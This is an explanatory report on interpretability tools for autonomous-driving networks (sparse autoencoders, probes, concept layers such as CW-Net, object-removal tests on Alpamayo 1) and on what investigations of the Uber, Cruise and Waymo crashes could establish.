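For language models, researchers have automated the naming. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, one copy of a model writes a short description of an entry from up to 15 passages that strongly activate it. A second copy uses only the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the entry. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5. This is a better test than looking for a theme by eye, because people can find themes even for randomly chosen directions. But it tests only whether the description predicts when the entry is active, and an active entry need not affect the output.

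### Dictionary entries in two driving models

Motzkus and Bernhard studied GTRS and iPAD, two end-to-end models that plan paths as well as perceive the scene. Each model scores candidate paths and selects the one with the highest score. The dictionary therefore mixes perception and planning, and its entries can't be read as the features of a stop-sign detector.

The dictionary was inserted at a point where each candidate path has its own activations. In one scene, an entry for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but lowered the score of the path straight ahead. Knowing that an entry is active is therefore not enough to tell whether it counts for or against a path.

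GTRS gives separate scores for properties such as progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. To measure an entry's influence on a score, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced the entry's activation with its average over the dataset and recorded how much the score changed. A group of entries that were active when a car was ahead influenced every score. This makes sense for the collision scores, where the influence grew when the researchers looked at paths likely to hit the car.

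One of the "car ahead" entries also clearly influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard explain this as a learned correlation, because a car stopped close ahead often means there is a traffic light or a junction. Tests with altered signs would have missed this link, which the researchers found by measuring each entry's influence on each score.

The finding still needs a follow-up test. The measurement used only the ten scenes that activated each entry most, and it recorded the size of the effect but not its direction. Part of the influence may be reasonable, because a car ahead limits how far a path can safely go and therefore whether it can cross a junction on red. Testing scenes with a red light but no car, and scenes with a car but no light, would help separate the two explanations.

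Using iPAD, Motzkus and Bernhard found that the rear camera had no influence on the model's output. Removing its images left the dictionary entries unchanged, and the gradient from the model's prediction to the camera was too small to measure. They suggest leaving the camera out or changing the training so that the model has to use it. The finding is valuable because someone who saw only the list of sensors would assume that the model uses the rear view. However, the gradient alone would have revealed this without the dictionary.

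### Switching off three entries

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They picked an entry that had a negative influence on several scores, and two others that were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and evaluated the paths GTRS chose on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The table shows the model's scores with the dictionary inserted, before and after they switched off the entries. Higher is better for every measure.

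| Measure | All entries on | Three entries off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The model became more cautious. Its progress fell by 0.10, while most other measures improved. Its compliance with traffic lights was already almost perfect and barely changed.

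Without the autoencoder, GTRS had scored 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder made the driving worse, so the improvement over the original model is 0.069 rather than 0.097. The autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations, but losing the other 0.5% was enough to change which paths the model chose.

Inserting a different dictionary could also change the driving score, even with no entries switched off. In the same study, a dictionary with 128 entries lowered the score to 0.418, and one with 1,024 entries raised it to 0.552. The score is evidently sensitive to small changes in this layer. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report a comparison with three randomly chosen entries switched off, which would have shown how much of the gain was due to the choice of entries.

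They also don't report using separate data to choose the entries and to test the effect. If they used the same scenes for both, the result may be partly specific to those scenes. The risk is smaller than if they had tried many combinations and kept the best, because they chose the entries by their influence on the model's own scores and measured success with an outside score. A proper test would still use new scenes.

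Motzkus and Bernhard do not say what the three entries represent. They identified the first by its effects and suspected that it caused harmful behaviour, but did not give it a name such as "car ahead". The experiment is good evidence that these entries affect the model's driving. It doesn't explain why the model drove too boldly, so an engineer couldn't use it to predict the conditions in which the problem would return.

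### Different dictionaries for the same network

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that retraining a dictionary with the same data and settings but different random starting values often produces substantially different entries. This is a reason to doubt that a dictionary shows what a network represents, since two engineers could get different lists of features for the same layer and have no obvious way to choose between them.

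Choi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the encoder, which must compute z in a single step. When they kept a trained dictionary fixed and searched for the best z for each input separately, they often got a better approximation. A dictionary trained on poor values of z may end up with different directions in each run.

Their own method, ConSDL, has no encoder. Instead, it searches for the z that minimises the loss for each input. It then readjusts the active entries without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. For example, with the loss given above, a λ of 0.2 and a single feature whose true strength is 1, the loss is lowest when z is 0.9, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. ConSDL also discourages near-duplicates by penalising entries that are active together and point in almost the same direction.

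Choi and colleagues paired each entry in one run's dictionary with an entry in another's and averaged the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical. They tested two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two language models, with several dictionary sizes. ConSDL averaged 0.84, 17.6% better than the average of six existing autoencoders but only 1.9% better than the strongest. The improvement was larger for the activations of the paired entries, at 35.9% over the average and 13.3% over the strongest.

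Average similarity can be high even when many entries have no good match. In the largest dictionary for CLIP, which had 12,288 entries, about 4,000 entries from a standard autoencoder had a similarity above 0.7 across runs. ConSDL raised this to about 9,000, which still left roughly a quarter of the entries without a close counterpart. As a first check on a suspicious entry, an engineer could train the dictionary again and see whether the entry reappears.

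ConSDL also changes how finely the features are divided. A standard autoencoder had one entry for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five similar ones that responded to details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. When Choi and colleagues enlarged the ConSDL dictionary, six entries for features such as fur, tails and muzzles replaced a single "golden retriever" entry. A stop sign could likewise be one entry in a small dictionary and several in a large one. The engineer's choice of dictionary size therefore helps determine what the network's features appear to be.

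Two runs can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a dictionary is right. But in artificial data with known features, Choi and colleagues found that the methods with more consistent directions also recovered more of the true ones, with a correlation of 0.90. ConSDL recovered nearly all of them in 16 settings. It was less consistent on real models, perhaps because they contain more features, or features that aren't straight directions. It also needs more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on relatively small models.

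### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual quality measures distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They also started with artificial data, in which they packed 3,200 known features into 100 units, with an average of 20 features active at a time. As in real networks, some features were much more common than others. The most common were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million.

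Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, which would normally count as a reasonable result. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

Learning the rarest features barely reduces the loss, because the loss averages over all samples. A feature that is active 20,000 times as often as another of the same strength contributes about 20,000 times as much to the error. This bias is a problem for cars because ordinary tests are also most likely to miss the features that matter only in rare situations.

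For real networks, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore used partly random dictionaries for two language models as a baseline. In the most successful version, each entry started in a random direction and had to stay within about 37 degrees of it. Such dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones:

- 0.79 instead of 0.85 for reproducing the activations
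- 0.87 instead of 0.90 for how well a description predicted an entry's activity
- 0.69 instead of 0.72 for identifying a concept, such as a positive review, from a single entry
- 0.73 instead of 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others

These dictionaries are less random than they sound, because training could still turn their entries considerably towards something meaningful. A direction 37 degrees away from its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. Two random directions in a layer with about 2,300 units, as in the smaller model, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for reproducing the activations dropped to 0.58, and the score for changing facts dropped to about 0.6.

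The comparison shows that a dictionary can do well on all four tests even when its directions are far from fully learned. It doesn't show that trained dictionaries are meaningless, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. If a car company reported only a high share of reproduced variation and a list of plausible names, a regulator would have little reason for confidence. The evidence would be stronger if the company also showed that its trained dictionary did clearly better than a partly random one.

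### Reading units without a dictionary

The need for dictionaries is in dispute. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single units are much more readable than researchers had believed. Cammarata helped find the best-known examples of superposition in InceptionV1 and now considers them mistakes. In one example, a car feature appeared to spread across dog units, but according to the essay, no later unit recovers the feature from that combination.

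Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known unit that responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. The unit may detect pointed objects, since it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. This contradicts Olah and colleagues' interpretation.

Cammarata attributes the unreadable later layers of InceptionV1 to problems in its design. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. If other researchers confirm this result for detectors, a car company could choose a design with readable units and would have less need for a second network to explain the first. But Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that such percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what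 one considers a single meaning.

In the same newspaper report, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different concern. He said that even if much of what a unit does makes sense, it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. A unit that detects pointed objects might have another role in combination with a second unit, and an engineer who examined either one alone would miss that role.

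### Finding a suspect feature and ruling one out

These tools are most useful for generating hypotheses that an engineer can test. Suppose a car's detector misses stop signs in front of trees. The engineer could look for dictionary entries that are more active in the missed cases than in the successful ones, switch each one off and run the detector again. If the stop-sign score recovers when a "foliage" entry is off, the engineer could then replace the trees in the image and see whether the score also recovers. The entry's name and the dictionary can both be imperfect, because the two experiments test the hypothesis directly.

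Ruling out a harmful feature is much harder, because the engineer would have to know that the dictionary was complete. Rare features may have no entry, and training more dictionaries may not help if they all mainly capture common features. A harmful feature could also lie in the small remainder that the dictionary fails to reproduce, which was enough to lower the driving score of GTRS.

Even a complete dictionary would leave combinations of entries to check. A dictionary with 256 entries has 32,640 possible pairs, and one with 12,288 entries has about 75 million. The entries for low sun and wet leaves might each be harmless alone but together suppress the detection of a stop sign.

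A full explanation of the network would remove this uncertainty, but the main teams that pursued one have changed their priorities. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in 2025. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has replaced its long-standing aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms with work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. So if an inspection finds no suspicious entries in a stop-sign detector, a regulator can't take that as proof that the detector has no dangerous shortcuts.

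## Reading out human concepts and explanations in words

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a network's activations, which people then have to name. Two other methods start with named concepts. One trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise a chosen concept from the network's activations. The other builds a layer of named concepts into the network and makes the decision pass through it. Some driving models can also write a reason for what they do. All three approaches give explanations in ordinary words, which are easy to understand but may not reflect how the network reached its decision.

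### Probes

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a stop-sign detector represents the trees behind a sign. They collect pictures of signs, label each one "trees" or "no trees", run them through the detector and save the activations of one layer. The engineer then trains a probe to predict the label from those activations, without changing the detector. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold.

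A layer with two units might have activations (0.9, 0.2) for a stop sign in front of trees and (0.1, 0.2) for a stop sign against the sky. A probe that answers "trees" whenever the first activation exceeds 0.5 is right in both cases. But if the next layer computes the raw stop-sign score as 30 times the second activation, the score is 6 both times. The network represents the trees, but the stop-sign score doesn't depend on them. An engineer who relied on the probe alone would wrongly suspect that the network uses trees to recognize stop signs.

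A network may carry such information because another output depends on it, or because no later layer has removed it. To find out whether a decision uses the information, the engineer has to change it and watch the output. In the example, lowering the first activation from 0.9 to 0.1 leaves the score at 6. In a real layer, where many units share the information, the engineer can use the probe's weights to choose a direction in which to change the activations.

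A linear probe can also miss information that a network uses, if no weighted sum of the activations separates inputs where a concept is present from those where it is absent. A more flexible probe might succeed, but it might also learn to compute the concept from other input details that remain in the activations. Researchers therefore tend to keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the raw input.

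### Predictions inside driving models

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used probes to test whether driving models predict where other vehicles will go. The models received data about the car itself, up to 127 other vehicles and the map, but no camera images, so the study concerns planning and not recognition. One model learned by imitating recorded drivers and another by trial and error in a simulator. A third, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once.

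The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 by 8 grid and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Since the raw input already allows a fair guess, they counted only the improvement over a probe trained on that input.

For the model that imitated drivers, the improvement grew until the training set reached about 10,000 scenes and then levelled off. Most of the gain came from simple cases such as driving straight, and much less came from turns. More training data helped the models ignore distant vehicles, but they still didn't reliably pick out the vehicles that mattered most for safety. In near-collisions, useful predictions about the critical vehicle often came too late. Ordinary driving scores did not reveal this weakness. The model trained by trial and error, for example, covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

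Jeon and colleagues also randomly removed other vehicles from the simulation. This should have made driving easier, but the models drove worse, which suggests that they partly relied on irrelevant vehicles. Emptier roads may also have differed from the training scenes, so the worse driving doesn't show which vehicles a model relied on.

To test whether the models used their predictions, the researchers changed the activations so that a wrong prediction about another vehicle became a correct one. They then used a second probe to read the car's own plan. In one scene, the model mispredicted the path of a vehicle driving alongside on the left. The car's decoded plan curved when it should have been straight, and correcting the prediction straightened the plan.

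This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers changed the information and observed an effect. But they observed the effect in a plan that a probe had decoded from the activations. The result supports a causal link between prediction and planning inside the model. It is weaker evidence that correcting a car's predictions would reduce crashes.

### Layers of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), each unit of one layer is trained to represent a human-named concept, and the later layers receive only that layer's outputs. A stop-sign classifier of this kind might score an image for "red", "octagonal" and "white lettering", and compute its answer from those three scores. If it missed a faded sign, an engineer might find that "red" scored only 0.2. The engineer could then set that score to 1 and rerun the later layers to see whether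 the low score caused the miss.

Koh and colleagues tested this on X-ray grading and bird identification. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and accuracy improved significantly when people corrected wrong concepts. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) proposes using concept layers to help argue that a safety-critical classifier is safe.

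The method needs training data with a label for every concept, which takes far more work than labelling the objects alone. It also restricts the network to features that someone thought to name. Someone designing such a layer in advance would probably not have included an equivalent of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have put a concept layer into a real self-driving car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and *Nature* published the final version of the paper in September 2026. The layer is in the planner, not in the perception system. Its input is a description of the car, the other road users, the map and the route, so CW-Net explains what the planner does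 with a list of objects but not how the car recognised them.

The original planner works in four steps:

1. It encodes the scene as a list of numbers.
2. It generates several candidate paths.
3. It combines the encoded scene with each path, which gives a separate list of numbers for every path.
4. Its last layer turns each of these lists into a score, called the reward, and the car follows the path with the highest reward.

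The planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving to give higher rewards to paths that a human driver would be likely to take. CW-Net replaces its last layer with two new ones. With zᵢ for the list of numbers belonging to path i, the calculation is:

concept scores for path i = C(zᵢ)

reward for path i = R(concept scores for path i)

The classifier C outputs a score for each type of driving situation, such as approaching a stopped vehicle or being close to a cyclist or a stop sign. The new reward layer, R, receives only these scores. The rest of the planner is unchanged.

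The team trained the two new layers together. C learned from scenes already labelled by situation, while R learned to prefer the paths that the original planner chose. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set contained 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts. In simulation, CW-Net's driving results differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure.

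CW-Net was much less accurate at recognising the concepts. The 2024 version of the paper gives a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% (the share of positive reports that are correct) and a recall of 77% (the share of true cases that the classifier finds). If 100 scenes contained a stopped vehicle ahead, a classifier with these averages would find 77 of them and raise about 260 false alarms. The published version also reports classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

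### Three unexplained stops

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. A dashboard screen showed the planned path, the detected objects and the concept scores as percentages. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and co-authored the CW-Net paper, describes the planner as an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps.

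In one test, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car farther from them, the score fell and the car drove off. This supports the display's explanation, though moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else.

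For this test, the team used a variant of CW-Net that computed the concept scores alongside the decision instead of basing the decision on them. The score could therefore suggest a cause, as a probe can, but the design didn't guarantee that the planner had used it.

At another location, the car repeatedly braked next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. Its speed and the concept score followed nearly the same course as before, with differences of 1.6 and 1.12 on a measure that averages more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

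Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle, and they found that peaks in this score also coincided with braking in other tests. However, the experiment doesn't show what at that location raised the score. To find out, an engineer would still have to change the planner's other inputs, such as the road layout or the route, one at a time.

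The cyclist test is the most important for safety because the car appeared to behave correctly. It reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the rider. The car's rule-based backup overruled the planner and stopped the car.

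The low score was a useful warning, but it couldn't show whether the planner was ignoring cyclists or the concept classifier was failing to recognise them. The classifier's recall is 77%, so a low score is sometimes a classifier error. To establish the cause, the investigators needed the planner's inputs and the record of what the backup had done.

### Studies with other people

The track tests involved very few people, so the team also ran studies online. In the 2024 version, 120 participants followed simulated versions of the three events. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and the other saw a generic one. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The difference was about 1.6 times the typical spread of the ratings, which is very large for a study of this kind.

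The explanations changed participants' beliefs, but a convincing false explanation could have done the same. If the display had wrongly identified a stopped vehicle as the cause, participants would probably also have been less likely to blame the cone. The evidence that their new beliefs were more accurate comes from the track, where the researchers moved the car, removed the cone and analysed the backup system.

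Asking people to predict what a car will do is a better test because their predictions can be wrong. The Rundown describes two such studies in the *Nature* version. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other involved 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. In that study, concept explanations improved predictions, including during surprising events.

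These results don't show that CW-Net prevents crashes. A person was driving in the public-road recordings for the larger study, and participants watched online with no car to control. According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on the project's website as a proof of concept tested with one type of planner in a limited number of situations. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. A safety driver might have only a second or two to do so before a collision.

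### Do the concept units mean what their labels say?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner chooses its path solely from the concept scores. Tomov makes the broader claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test contradicts this, since the backup stopped the car when the planner would have driven on, so the claim can hold only for braking that the planner itself chooses.

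Even for the planner, the design guarantees that the decision passes through the concept units, but not that a unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" responds only to stopped vehicles. Reasons for doubt include low precision and leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond what their labels describe.

Leakage is easiest to see in the stop-sign classifier with units for "red", "octagonal" and "white lettering". Suppose a red sign scores 0.95 for "red" in front of trees and 0.85 against the sky. Both scores correctly indicate that the sign is red. But if the last step reports a stop sign only when "red" exceeds 0.9, the classifier will miss signs against the sky. Its decision then depends on whether there are trees behind the sign, although the layer has no unit for trees and every displayed concept is correct.

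CW-Net's design could allow a lot of leakage because it computes separate concept scores for each candidate path. The reward layer's choice of path must depend on how these scores differ, since scores that described only the scene would be the same for every path.

Suppose "approaching stopped vehicle" scores 0.72 for driving on and 0.70 for braking, and the reward is -50 times the score. The rewards are -36 and -35, so the car brakes. A driver would see a score of about 70% on the display, but the decision depends on the difference of 0.02. Part of this difference may be legitimate, because driving on brings the car closer to a stopped vehicle. But the difference could also encode the curve of the road, the speed limit or anything else that helps to reproduce the original planner's choices.

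The simulation results are consistent with leakage, though the evidence is indirect. CW-Net matched the original planner to within 1%, even though its scores were a poor guide to the labelled situations. If the scores had carried only the labelled information, their many errors would probably have made the driving worse. A useful control would be to train the same planner with an equal number of unlabelled units. If it drove just as well, the good driving results would be little evidence that the labels describe what the units do.

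Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 before the next layer would greatly reduce leakage. In the stop-sign example, 0.95 and 0.85 would both become 1, and the trees would no longer affect the decision. But rounding often lowers accuracy because the network loses information it had been using. In CW-Net, it could also give many candidate paths identical scores.

Editing the scores by hand, as Koh and colleagues did, can show that a unit influenced a decision, for instance if the planner drives on when "approaching stopped vehicle" is set to zero. To find out what the unit means, an engineer also has to change the scene, such as by adding and removing a stopped vehicle while keeping everything else the same.

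CW-Net can indicate that the planner is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why the planner treated them as similar. They suggest also comparing the scene with specific training examples, which might help an engineer see the resemblance.

The method also cannot explain what happens before the planner. If the perception system mistook a red poster for a stop sign, a high score for being close to a stop sign could correctly explain why the planner stopped, but not why the detector made the mistake. If the detector missed a real sign and the map didn't contain it either, nothing would raise the score. Explaining either error in named concepts would require a concept layer in the detector itself.

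### Reasons written by the driving model

A driving model that writes in sentences can express concepts outside a fixed list. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, for example, produces a short written reason along with a driving path. One part of the model encodes the camera images, a language model processes them, and a third part generates the path. Such a model could write that it is slowing down because a branch has fallen across the lane, even if nobody had defined a concept for fallen branches.

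The written reason may omit things that affect the path, because the part that generates the path uses the language model's internal activations, which hold much more information than a sentence. Tomov warns that natural-language explanations may be understandable but inaccurate. The same caution applies to explanations from Tesla's network if they come from a side branch.

To test a written reason, an engineer can remove the object it mentions and run the model again. Suppose a model writes "stopping for the stop sign" and plans to stop. There are four possible results when the engineer removes the sign from the image:

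| Written reason | Planned path | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The sign affected both |
| Changes | Stays the same | The sign affected the text, but the model would have stopped anyway |
| Stays the same | Changes | The sign affected the path, but the text doesn't reflect its removal |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The sign in this image affected neither |

When the explanation and the path both change, the sign could still have influenced them separately. If the model writes its reason before it generates the path, the engineer can also leave the image alone and change the text to "the road is clear". If the path changes, the text affects it. If the path stays the same, the model is probably relying directly on the image.

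### Removing objects from the picture

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) carried out the path part of this test, measuring Alpamayo 1's planned paths but not its written reasons. They argued that the path determines whether the car is safe. The written reasons can also stay the same while the path shifts by a dangerous amount.

The 210 source images came from the nuScenes recordings of Boston and Singapore, each taken from the most crowded moment of its scene. One program detected the objects and another traced their outlines. An image generator then removed one object at a time and filled the gap with a plausible background, producing 3,062 pairs of original and altered images.

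Alpamayo 1 generates several possible paths with some randomness, so the researchers averaged the paths for each image. They then measured the distance between the two average paths at each moment:

average deviation = sum of the distances ÷ number of moments

final deviation = distance at the last moment

If the paths are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres apart at three successive moments, the average deviation is 0.5 metres and the final deviation is 0.9 metres. The researchers ranked the objects within each scene by average deviation.

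Cars came first in 78 of the 210 scenes, people in 48 and traffic lights in 41. A stop sign came first in 1% of scenes, and a tennis racket in one scene. Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Removing a red light shifted the path by an average of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. These averages cover only the 119 of 531 traffic lights whose colour the researchers could determine automatically.

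Some object has to come first in every scene, even if all the differences are due to chance, so the tennis racket result is less alarming than it sounds. Chance clearly played a large part. When the researchers ran the whole test three times with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and an object's rank varied by nearly five places on average. About 40% of the objects that ranked in the top three stayed there.

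Panda and colleagues take this instability as a sign that the model rarely depends on a single object, but the random choice of paths could produce the same pattern. Running the model repeatedly on unaltered images would show how far the average path moves by chance. Only shifts clearly larger than that would be good evidence of an object's influence.

Larger objects also tended to have more influence. A nearby bus looks larger and matters more than a distant one, but removing it requires the image generator to fill in more of the picture, so flaws in the new background may account for part of the effect.

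The test conditions were also unusual, because the researchers blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. The rankings may not apply to normal driving, since an object that dominates in a still image might matter less when the model also has information about its motion.

Removing an object could shift the model's path a lot even if the model had been using that object badly. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the closest of the model's paths nearer to the human driver's path. In one scene, removing one car brought it 2.49 metres nearer, which suggests that the model had given that car too much weight.

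These measurements aren't yet precise enough to check a written reason. If Alpamayo 1 wrote that it was slowing for a pedestrian who ranked second in one run and seventh in the next, the ranking couldn't confirm or refute that reason. Averaging many more paths per image would reduce the effect of chance, and the researchers could then record the text alongside the path to see whether the same object affects both.

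## What crash investigations and recalls could and could not establish

Public investigations of self-driving cars rely mainly on logs, which record what the software output and when. A log can show that a car labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle, but not why. In the best-documented cases, investigators worked out how a wrong output led to a crash or a traffic violation, and the companies changed their software. The investigators seldom explained why the software had produced the wrong output.

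### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the car labelled the woman and where it expected her to go.

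| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and continuing along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the left lane |
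| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The label affected the predicted path in two ways. The software gave most objects a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed.

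Suppose an object is 6 metres to the side of the car's path, and half a second later it is 5 metres away. It is approaching at 2 metres per second and will reach the path 2.5 seconds later. If the object's label changes at the second measurement, the software deletes the first. With only one position, the software can't calculate a speed and may predict that the object will stay where it is.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the "bicycle" label first appeared. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, 26 while the force built up and 16 at full force. A correct prediction at that moment could therefore have prevented the crash.

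The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, since it was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. Uber's system also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

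The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of several contributing factors. It did not establish why the classifier chose each label. The NTSB said the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. But according to the same report, the software could predict a crossing path for people away from crosswalks as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so it must have been able to apply that label there.

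The classifier may have treated a nearby crosswalk as evidence for "pedestrian", or the bicycle may have changed the outline the lidar measured. Engineers could test both ideas by replaying the recorded data, once with a crosswalk added to the map and once with the bicycle's lidar points removed.

Uber didn't need to know why an object's label changed to make the system safer. It changed the software to keep the object's earlier positions when the label changes, and to allow hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. But these changes don't make the label more accurate, and a classifier that steadily labelled a pedestrian as a vehicle could still give the planner a wrong prediction of where the person was going.

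### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first impact.

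The serious perception errors came after the impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the Cruise car detected the other car's collision and slowed slightly before hitting the woman, but then failed to locate her. She had fallen, and most of her body, though not her legs, was outside the lidar's view. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

The software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. The car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged the woman about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. If it had recognised this, it might not have tried to pull over.

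Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes the company as saying that its "Collision Detection Subsystem" could make a car pull over when it should stay put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground. The quoted description doesn't indicate whether this subsystem was a neural network or a set of written rules. If it was rules-based, engineers could have stepped through it to find the error.

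The lidar's partial view plausibly explains why the car misidentified the type of collision, and that is a limit of the sensor's field of view rather than of what a network had learned. The designers chose to have the car move after a collision. A rule that the car must remain stopped whenever it loses track of a nearby person would have protected the woman even if the car had still misidentified the collision.

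Koopman (2024), a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from Exponent's review, which is public only in redacted form, and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Both reports describe the errors in detail, but Cruise's safety engineering practices, which should have caught those errors, were outside their scope.

The case also shows that a log needs careful interpretation. According to The Autopian, Cruise wrote in answers prepared for journalists that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times". Exponent later found that the car had failed to locate her. The two statements might use different meanings of "detected", since her legs remained in view, but they give opposite impressions of the car's perception. Cruise also left the dragging out of the prepared answers. Cruise reports that California suspended its driverless permits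 that month, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed in a meeting that the car had moved forward and dragged her.

### The utility pole in Phoenix, 2024

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map of 672 cars, and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A collision could occur only if four conditions coincided:

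- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

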